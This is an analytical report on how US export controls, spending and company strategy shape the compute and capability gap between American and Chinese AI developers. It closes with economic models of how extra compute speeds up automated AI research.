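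The speakers also had interests that may have biased their statements. Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying to get off American restriction lists. A developer can also make its models look more impressive by emphasising its lack of chips. Wu was talking to investors and had Alibaba's own chips to promote. Tang's warning is more credible in that respect, because he played down his own company's progress soon after it listed on the stock market, but he was guessing about models he hadn't seen.

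### Chinese models on American chips

When Moonshot stopped taking subscribers in July, it was already planning to publish K3's parameters by the 27th. Other companies could then run the model on their own chips and sell access to people whom Moonshot couldn't serve. Chan, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, said that the shortage of compute made publishing models more attractive to Chinese companies but did not fully explain why they did it.

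Few people can run such a model at home. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes 4 bits, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs at least 18 H100s to load it. Most users therefore go to a company that rents or owns many chips, and outside China those chips are usually American.

In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Sam Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2026) found at least 16 companies headquartered outside China that offered DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. American start-ups such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia helps its customers set them up. China has few advanced chips to spare for export, but its models can spread wherever American chips are for rent. Bresnick and his co-authors see a contradiction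 in American policy because the government wants the world to adopt both American chips and American models, but selling the chips helps Chinese models compete.

American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service, according to Chan, and Gordon reported that the software company Cursor used Kimi to build its coding agent Composer 2.

Customers pay the host that runs the model, and the host pays for chips, electricity and staff. Liao explains in *China AI System #4* that the model's developer has no automatic claim to a share, since customers pay for a reliable service, not for the parameters. Moonshot has negotiated with Amazon's cloud division for a share, according to 虎嗅. It also sells access to its models directly, so every outside host both advertises Kimi and competes with Moonshot. This competition matters because foreign customers have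 become the main source of growth for Chinese developers. Graylin and colleagues found that people in China pay for AI video but very little for text.

The company that hosts a model also gets the usage data. This data shows what users ask for and where the model fails, which helps a developer improve the next version. If an American company runs the model on its own servers, the developer normally sees none of the prompts. James Landay of Stanford University warned in an interview with Scientific American that a published model might still send data back to its developer. The parameters can't do this alone, but a careless host could run software from the developer that transmits data, or give an agent based on the model unrestricted internet access.

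China's clearest gain is influence. Companies that build products on Qwen or Kimi get used to Chinese models, and Bresnick and colleagues argue that this adds to China's soft power and advances Beijing's goal of becoming the leading AI supplier, especially in poorer countries. This influence depends partly on companies outside China's control, because an American host can drop a Chinese model at any time.

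Chinese developers don't gain the use of the American chips that run their models. When Amazon runs a DeepSeek model for a customer, its chips do that customer's work, and DeepSeek can't use them to test a new training method. DeepSeek would have to rent the chips to do that, and the November rule restricts such rentals. Foreign hosts are even less suited to secret work, because a Chinese laboratory or military unit would have to put its unreleased model or confidential prompts on a machine that an American company controls. Publishing a model also makes it available to every rival, so a published model gives China no capability that others lack.

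Outside hosts can still help a developer's research indirectly. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 80 to serve customers. If other hosts take on a quarter of that work, the company has 40 units for research instead of 20. But it also loses the revenue from those customers, which it may need to buy or rent more chips. Customers who want a new model on its first day often have to go to the developer. Moonshot ran short of compute at that stage in both July and October.

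## Rule changes: how much of each gap export controls caused

China would have fewer AI chips than the United States even if Washington had never restricted their sale, because American companies spend several times as much on them. The effect of the controls therefore depends on how each gap compares with the gap that would exist without them. If Chinese models are six months behind and would otherwise have been four months behind, the controls added two months to the capability lag. The compute gap is a ratio, so the comparison requires division instead of subtraction. If the ratio is eight and would otherwise have been four, the controls doubled it.

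Nobody can observe what would have happened without export controls, but analysts can estimate how much of each gap other causes would produce, or look at what happened after each rule change. The rules have changed several times since early 2025, with some changes tightening controls and others loosening them.

### Money, Beijing and company strategy

Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make capital investments of more than $750 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly $100 billion it expected from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which uses a different set of companies, projects that China's AI investment will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one,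 which makes the American one 5 to 6.7 times as large.

These ratios are not far below 8.1, the current ratio of total compute. Spending and compute are related as follows:

compute ratio = spending ratio × ratio of compute per dollar

The world's stock of AI chips nearly tripled in 2026, so most of it is less than a year old and one year's spending is a fair basis for comparison. If American companies spend 5 to 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones, they need only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much compute per dollar to end up with 8.1 times as much compute. By this estimate, spending explains most of the gap, and the controls explain the rest because Chinese companies have to pay smugglers' prices or buy slower domestic chips.

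Goldman warned that investment figures exaggerate the gap in computing power. Data centres cost much less to build in China, and the Chinese government plans to put 2 trillion yuan into computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Spread evenly, that would add about $60 billion a year to the Chinese total and lower the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 7.5 to below 5, so the difference in spending would explain less of the compute gap.

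The bigger problem with this reckoning is that low spending is partly an effect of the controls, since a company can't spend money on chips that nobody may sell to it. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% from a year earlier, while its revenue grew by only 8%. A company that can multiply its investment by six within a year was not short of money when the year began. Something else limited Tencent's spending in 2025, perhaps the supply of chips or its own caution. A chip shortage also reduces income, as Moonshot found when it had to turn away subscribers.

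Money has become a tighter limit since then. Tencent went from 147 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March 2026 to 14 billion of net debt at the end of September, mainly because it paid for computing power in advance, according to the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*. Smaller companies have less money to draw on. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Chinese AI laboratories' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's investment. It also reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report on financing, thinks money will probably be more decisive than chips in the long run.

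Chinese companies also chose to invest less. In the second quarter of 2026, the big Chinese cloud companies put 25% of their sales into capital investment, against 33% at their American counterparts. Over the preceding four quarters, their investment grew by 30%, while the Americans' grew by 76%. These are estimates by the investment bank Jefferies in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

Another cause is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its 2026 investment budget by at least 25% and gave domestic chips a larger share of it, partly to follow Beijing's wishes.

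Company strategy probably matters more for the capability lag than for the number of chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the company had deliberately made the assistant in its messaging app WeChat weaker than Meta's Muse. Tencent wants all 1.4 billion users to have an adequate assistant first, and Lau expects it to catch up with Muse in 12 to 18 months. A company with this goal will train small, cheap models, and its best model may trail the frontier for that reason. (A company with more chips might have chosen a different goal, of course.)

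A rough guess is that the ratio of American to Chinese total compute would be between four and seven without controls, instead of 8.1. The high end assumes that Chinese companies would have spent no more than they did. The low end comes from the Institute for Progress estimate that the American advantage in new compute would fall below four if Nvidia could sell China a chip half as fast as its best. That would require Chinese companies to buy these chips in very large numbers, but in 2025 they turned down a chip they could legally buy.

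### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales of the main AI chip Nvidia still offered there. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, when it could get licences again. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and Nvidia blamed the weak sales on geopolitics and Chinese competition.

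H20 sales didn't recover when the American ban ended, so Beijing's policy probably explains more of the lack of H20s in late 2025 than Washington's does. The ban may have contributed by showing Chinese buyers how suddenly their supply could stop.

The lost chips were also a small part of China's compute. At the 2024 rate of about a million H20s a year, three months without them would have deprived China of some 37,000 H100-equivalents, little more than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of its total compute. Over nine months, the loss would have been about 4%. The loss was larger for inference, since the H20 has high memory bandwidth, but it was too small to change frontier models' scores much. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five and eight months after the ban, trailed the frontier by about as much as Chinese models usually had.

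On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect two days later and would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Without the Diffusion Rule, data centres in Southeast Asia could more easily buy the chips that Chinese companies rented, so rented compute grew while another source shrank.

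Some buyers also turned to smugglers. Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct sales of chips, according to a researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The researcher thought that smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, then declined or became harder to see. Nanos and colleagues disagree about the timing. They found in trade data that the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped to $350,000–450,000 in 2026, too high for ordinary servers, and they estimated that the trade was worth at least $11 billion that year. Either way, a ban on one chip reduces China's total by less than the number of banned chips, because some buyers find replacements.

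### The H200 licences of 2026

The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and a BIS rule allowing this came into force on 15 January 2026. BIS now decided licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, an exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits the volume for China to half of what American customers receive. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the best chip that Chinese companies could legally import was now nearly seven times as fast as the previous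 best.

Chinese models seemed to get closer to the frontier in the following months, from eight months behind with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to about five with Kimi K3 in July, though these gaps were measured on different tests. The H200 may not be the reason. DeepSeek released V4 Pro only three months after the rule, so H200s can hardly have contributed much to it, and K3 probably depended on chips in foreign data centres. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together also invested 105% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, by Jefferies' estimate, and much of this money went to AI chips of all kinds.

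Permission to sell did not guarantee sales either. At the same time, the United States raised its tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and had to pass a test in the United States before export, so the tariff could make them more expensive for Chinese buyers. Beijing also continued to promote domestic chips. According to Rhodium Group, it was trying to do without American chips for self-reliance, just when Washington had decided to sell better ones.

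Chinese companies could also keep renting chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. But it told data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

### The remote-access rule

The further notice came in November. Renting had been legal under BIS's own interpretation of the law. BIS concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

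The new interim final rule, RIN 0694-AK50, took effect on 19 November 2026. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the press release from BIS (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It has several parts, which Morrison Foerster sets out in detail:

- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to Chinese companies. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
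- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for American companies.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a restricted one.

The threshold of 12 million is low. A B300 scores 54,000 on this measure (speed multiplied by number of bits), so about 220 B300s, or three racks, would reach it, as would about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's 2024 cluster for V3 would have scored almost three times the threshold. The rule should hurt training more than inference, because a company can run copies of a model in many small, separate data centres, but splitting a large training run between them is much harder.

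*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same month, after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese customers access to American chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Huang was chief executive again by 4 December.

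Companies then went further than the law required. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks suspended loans for data centres there, and operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Some of this caution may fade with the scandal, so the compute lost in the first weeks is a poor measure of what the rule alone will do.

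Prices are the clearest early sign that the restrictions have had an effect. The cost of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, The Business Times reports, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Inside China, the price of restricted chips rose. A fall in worldwide demand would have lowered prices in both places, so the divergence suggests that the restrictions are keeping Chinese buyers from getting the chips.

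### Late models and slower growth

Chinese companies described the consequences within days. Tencent had released a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months: a preview of Hy3 in late April, the full version in July, a preview of Hy4 in August and the full version on 4 November. At that pace, investors could expect Hy5 around the new year. On 18 November Lau told them that the next version would take longer because the rule affected training, and that "it sets everyone back in China."

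Tencent did not expect the same trouble with inference. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle that work. Tencent had recently begun to rent out more of its own chips to other companies, and its cloud revenue grew by 35% in the quarter. So the company expected slower model development but no loss of service, the opposite of Heim's scenario, in which a country keeps up at the frontier but can't serve many users. This is probably because Tencent trained its best models on foreign chips and served small ones in China. Its Hy4 Flash costs 95% less than the full Hy4.

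Alibaba expected more damage to its business. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, said growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45% but would return to 50% or more by 2028. He thought it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models, and said Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models. Alibaba does not expect to make many more of those chips until 2027 or 2028.

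The start-ups had less room to adjust. The Business Times reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late and could slip into 2027, and that Moonshot expected losing all its overseas compute to at least double the usual six months between its major releases. If the time Moonshot needs for a new model is inversely proportional to its compute, a doubled interval implies that about half of its research compute is abroad. Moonshot may keep some of it, since data centres can still apply for licences and small rentals remain legal.

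These are all predictions made less than a month after the rule took effect. No test has yet shown that a Chinese model is further behind because of it. Executives also have reasons to slant what they tell investors. A company with a late model can blame the US government, and one that wants to protect its share price can say that domestic chips will make up the shortfall.

### The crackdown on distillation

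The rule wasn't the only thing slowing Chinese developers in November. OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train other models on their models' answers, and one of the people who spoke about Z.ai said these safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was delayed. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, too late to have done much to make Z.ai miss that date, so the safeguards are the better explanation. The rule is more relevant to the additional delay into 2027.

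Suppose a developer with all its chips, and with the help of distillation, needs three months to build its next model. Distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third. Now it loses half its chips, or loses access to the stronger model, or both:

| | Months needed |
|---|---|
| All chips, distillation possible | 3 |
| Half the chips, distillation possible | 6 |
| All chips, no distillation | 9 |
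| Half the chips, no distillation | 18 |

With both restrictions, the model is 15 months late. Restoring chip access alone would save 9 months, and allowing distillation again alone would save 12. These savings add up to 21 months, more than the whole delay, because each restriction causes more delay when the other is in place. There is therefore no correct way to divide the 15 months between them. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of chip controls and the laboratories that blocked distillation could each claim most of the credit.

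Blocking distillation doesn't remove any chips, so changes in chip rental prices and cloud growth are easier to attribute to the export rule than a delayed model release is. Companies that had relied heavily on foreign chips but little on distillation should slow down mainly because of the rule. To identify them, researchers would need to know how much each company used both, and the companies have good reasons not to publish that information.

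Before November, Chinese models were five or six months behind, so the controls can't have delayed them by more than that unless Chinese companies would otherwise have been ahead. A follower with plenty of chips would still have trailed by the length of a training run, perhaps three months. That leaves two or three months that the controls could explain, though spending and strategy may account for some of that time. If the guess of four to seven is about right, the controls account for a larger share of the gap in total compute, but still well short of all of it.

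### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how the compute gap would develop under two policies. They compared the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented compute. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how fast China increases its chip production.

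| Policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | grows slowly | 7 | 5 |
| Transactional | grows fast | 7 | 3 |
| Strict | grows slowly | 12 | 17 |
| Strict | grows fast | 12 | 5 |

Rhodium expects a ratio of about 6 in 2027 without strict enforcement, compared with 12 under strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would therefore halve Chinese companies' compute, so in this model smuggled chips, H200s and rented chips make up about half of what they would otherwise have that year. If the American stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.9 a year, doubling the ratio puts China another eight months behind in total compute. The effect on the best Chinese model could be much smaller, or it could be larger if training runs are already near the limit of what a Chinese laboratory can manage.

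The ratio at first rises to a peak of 7 even in the transactional scenario, because Rhodium assumes that the government closes the unregulated routes under either policy. That is a strong assumption given the record so far. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios is more likely, because American officials fear Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House shifts between the two camps. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, a technology research firm, thinks China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals whose processing it dominates.

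By 2030, Chinese production matters as much as American policy in these figures. Strict enforcement makes the ratio 3.4 times as large as a deal would if Chinese production grows slowly (17 against 5), but only 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly (5 against 3).

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The case for tighter controls rests largely on the prospect of automated AI research. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and its allies in Washington believe that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. They add that the United States can safely slow its own frontier development, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, only if China slows too.

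Huang and other opponents of tighter controls see research automation as ordinary progress. They argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry, while sales keep it dependent on American technology, which gives Washington leverage. Huang also said in June that officials should name specific risks before restricting exports. This is reasonable because a rule meant to stop weapons research may need a different threshold from one meant to delay new chatbots.

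Each side would profit from the policy it recommends. Nvidia wants to sell chips to one of the largest markets. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models cost much less, and those companies would be weaker rivals if they had fewer chips. Lau, who predicted that the controls would speed up the Chinese chip industry, runs a company that would like to buy Nvidia's chips again. Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong, so Wu has a reason to praise domestic chips.

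Some evidence supports the argument about self-reliance. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that within two weeks of the new rule, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting money. The sums are large, because Tencent expects to keep investing at about its 2026 peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. This money will pay for engineers and factories that Chinese chipmakers could not otherwise afford.

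Beijing was already pushing for self-reliance when Washington offered the H20 and the H200, so selling chips does not reliably keep China dependent on them. Huawei's output is currently limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory rather than a lack of orders. More orders may relieve that shortage over several years, but they won't do so quickly, partly because the controls also cover chipmaking machines.

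Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of how much this dispute matters. Suppose Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese chip production grow fast and a deal makes it grow slowly. The ratio in 2027 is then 12 under strict controls and 7 under the deal, and by 2030 it is 5 under either policy. Even on Huang's assumption, then, strict controls give the United States a larger advantage in the next few years and the same advantage by 2030. But they reduce its leverage after that, because China would by then make most of its own chips and Washington could no longer cut it off. The larger gap in 2027 is worth more than that leverage if research automation gives the leader a decisive advantage before 2030, but the leverage could be worth more if automation's effects build up slowly over decades, as Huang expects.

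## Economic models and laboratory data: what more compute does for automated AI research

How much the United States would gain from a larger compute gap in 2027 depends on what extra chips do for AI research. When AI systems do part of that research, a laboratory uses some of its chips to run the AI researchers, which write code, set up tests and read the results, and others to run the experiments they design. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers without reducing the compute each has for experiments.

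When people did nearly all the research, chips were needed only to run experiments. OpenAI could pay for far more experiments than a Chinese company could, but it still had to hire people to plan and interpret them. A Chinese company could also hire good researchers, however few chips it had. Automation makes hiring less useful, because extra research labour now also takes chips.

### What OpenAI's researchers do with AI

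OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the median member of its research staff used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. One in ten used more than $7,000. AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked, although until June they had worked fewer total hours than people. OpenAI's November report of the same name put the median at $2,400 a day. This rapid, roughly fourfold increase fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis.

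A company short of chips would struggle to copy this. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. The $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research compute, by Denain and Wu's count, would pay for 235 people at that rate and leave nothing for experiments. (List prices are higher than the cost of running the chips, so a company that uses its own model would pay less.)

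Heavy use doesn't show how much useful research the agents do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. In the September data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its compute had grown too, so the agents can't be the only cause. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

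### From more chips to faster research

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart can do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute edge because research divides imperfectly into parallel work. The result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth running next, so ten experiments at once teach less than ten in a row. The estimate is close to a square root:

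speed ratio = (compute ratio)^b, with b = 0.5

The square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Nobody has measured *b* well, so it is worth seeing what other values would give:

| Exponent b | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Speed with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 |

The two columns compare the countries in two ways. Parrack's 3.5 is the ratio between two laboratories, while ten is close to the national ratio (8.1 in Pilz and Khan's estimate, nine in Parrack's). National totals include chips that serve users, rank videos or belong to companies that do no frontier research. They also combine the chips of competing laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their results from each other, so each repeats some of the other's experiments, and together they learn less than one laboratory with all their chips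 would.

For a race between the best laboratories, the relevant compute ratio is therefore about four or five, between the American leaders and the strongest Chinese laboratory, ByteDance's Seed. Most other Chinese laboratories are much further behind. Chinese companies that use most of their chips to serve customers are further behind in research compute than in total compute. If the gap in research compute is 25-fold, the square-root rule implies that OpenAI would do research five times as fast.

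Epoch AI found that the capability lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and by mid-2026 it was about five or six. If American laboratories had moved 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones over that period, the lag would have grown by almost six months every year. One reason it didn't is probably that Parrack's figure is for research in which AI does much of the work, which is recent even at OpenAI. Another is that Chinese developers could copy methods and distill American models instead of discovering everything themselves. The 1.9 is best read as the relative speed of original research, before any copying.

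### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

How large *b* should be depends on what holds research back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In a laboratory staffed only by people, ten times as many chips raise only the second factor, and research goes 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. In a fully automated laboratory, the chips also supply the labour. If ten times as many AI researchers did ten times as much useful work, research would go ten times as fast. If they did only √10 times as much because they duplicated work and waited for each other, it would go about five times as fast. By this formula, Parrack's exponent is reasonable while people still mostly direct the research, but rather cautious once the research runs without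 them.

The formula comes up in a dispute about Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, since different analyses of the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check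 much of this.

Tadepalli objects that training compute isn't the only kind. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and part of the effect should be attributed to that compute. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of their combined effect to labour. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half. The argument rests on incentives, and data on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew would test it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, but it gives only a snapshot from inside the company, which can't show growth.

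A stronger view is that compute is practically the only constraint. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends at OpenAI between 2019 and 2025: research compute and the length of tasks its models could complete both grew at steady rates. In their model, a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*, and efficiency improves according to

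dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is compute for experiments. A positive β means that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If both trends are steady, the growth of task length must be proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one halves the other. Adding human labour to the equation hardly changes this. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%, mainly because OpenAI's staff had grown by only 1.6 times a year.

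Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same while the compute varies. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both, and the fit explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. This supports only the link between training compute and ability, not the basic model's assumption that labour is unimportant for finding better algorithms. Task lengths have grown faster in 2026 than the steady trend in the study's data, as one would expect if AI labour had begun to matter.

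Their model implies, though they don't discuss it, that if a Chinese laboratory's compute follows the same path as an American one's some years later, and neither copies the other, its algorithms and models will follow with the same delay. A 3.5-fold compute gap corresponds to 14 months if the leader's compute grows 2.9-fold a year and 11 months if it grows fourfold, so the capability lag would settle at 11 to 14 months. It would not widen forever, because the leading laboratory works on harder problems and loses its advantage in speed. The measured lag is about half as long, and copying is the obvious candidate to explain the difference.

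AI Futures Project gives labour more weight but reaches a similar conclusion about China. In its model of very advanced research automation, a thousand times as much labour, all of it as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times as fast. It therefore thinks that having two to four times as much talent would barely help China. That doesn't quite follow. If speed follows a power of labour, the exponent is ln 25 / ln 1,000 = 0.47, so four times as much talent makes research 1.9 times as fast, which would cancel Parrack's whole compute edge. Better reasons to discount Chinese talent are that a laboratory needs it in one place and that it matters less as AI systems do more of the work.

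Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks that labour can go much further. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any additional hardware. Davidson calls a shortage of compute the best objection to this scenario, but doesn't expect it to stop the loop until the late stages. The crux is how well labour can substitute for experiments, which economists often describe with the formula

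speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to zero, substitution is fairly easy, and a thousand times as much labour makes research about 32 times as fast. When ρ is −0.4, the same increase makes research 4.9 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than 5.7 times as fast. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research, and a small change in its value is enough to turn an explosion into a moderate acceleration.

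The dispute matters less for the comparison between countries. If experiments are the bottleneck, a country with more chips can run more experiments, and its rival can't make up the difference with clever researchers. If labour is the bottleneck and AI supplies it, the country with more chips also has more labour. Chips would matter little only if human labour remained the bottleneck, and OpenAI's usage figures suggest that it is becoming less of one.

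Some methods also produce large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson expects this pattern to have little effect on the feedback loop. It could still hurt a laboratory short of chips, which might test such a method at small scale, see almost no gain and drop it.

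### When a better model is worth more than extra copies

The comparison so far assumes that the two laboratories have equally good models. If one model is weaker, it may be unable to do some of the research at all. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five. Ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success, so extra chips can make up for a mediocre model if a test can identify the right answer. More attempts don't help if the model never succeeds. GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of METR's tasks near the limit of its ability.

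Naam (2026) reviews what is known about agents working in parallel in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* and reaches much the same view. More agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Naam doubts that even millions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

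The capability lag therefore matters most when the research consists of long tasks that only the best model can finish. A laboratory six months behind can give its model tasks only about a third as long as the leader can, so its researchers have to divide up the work and check it more often. Last year's model may be good enough to monitor training runs or repeat a test with different settings, in which case the number of copies the laboratory can run matters.

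Extra compute can sometimes increase research ability as well as speed. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) points out that some recent models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they did during training. Tillman expects laboratories to get better at this. If so, two laboratories with identical models could have quite different research abilities, because only one had enough compute to let its model think for that long. A benchmark that gave both models the same amount of compute would show no lag between them.

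### A six-month lead and a compute edge together

A leader with a better model and more chips can use both to build the next model. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's doubling probably meets Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra adds that if acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

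A much slower version is enough to show how the advantages combine. Measure progress in months of research at the rival's present speed. Let the leader start six months ahead, let its compute make research 1.9 times as fast, and let every six months of progress make either side's research 10% faster because its AI researchers are better. Speeds change once every half-year. In the first half-year the rival covers 6 months of progress, while the leader covers 1.9 × 1.1 × 6 = 12.5. The leader's advantage then develops as follows:

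| Leader's advantages | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, equal compute | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| No lead, 3.5 times the compute | 0 | 12 | 36 |
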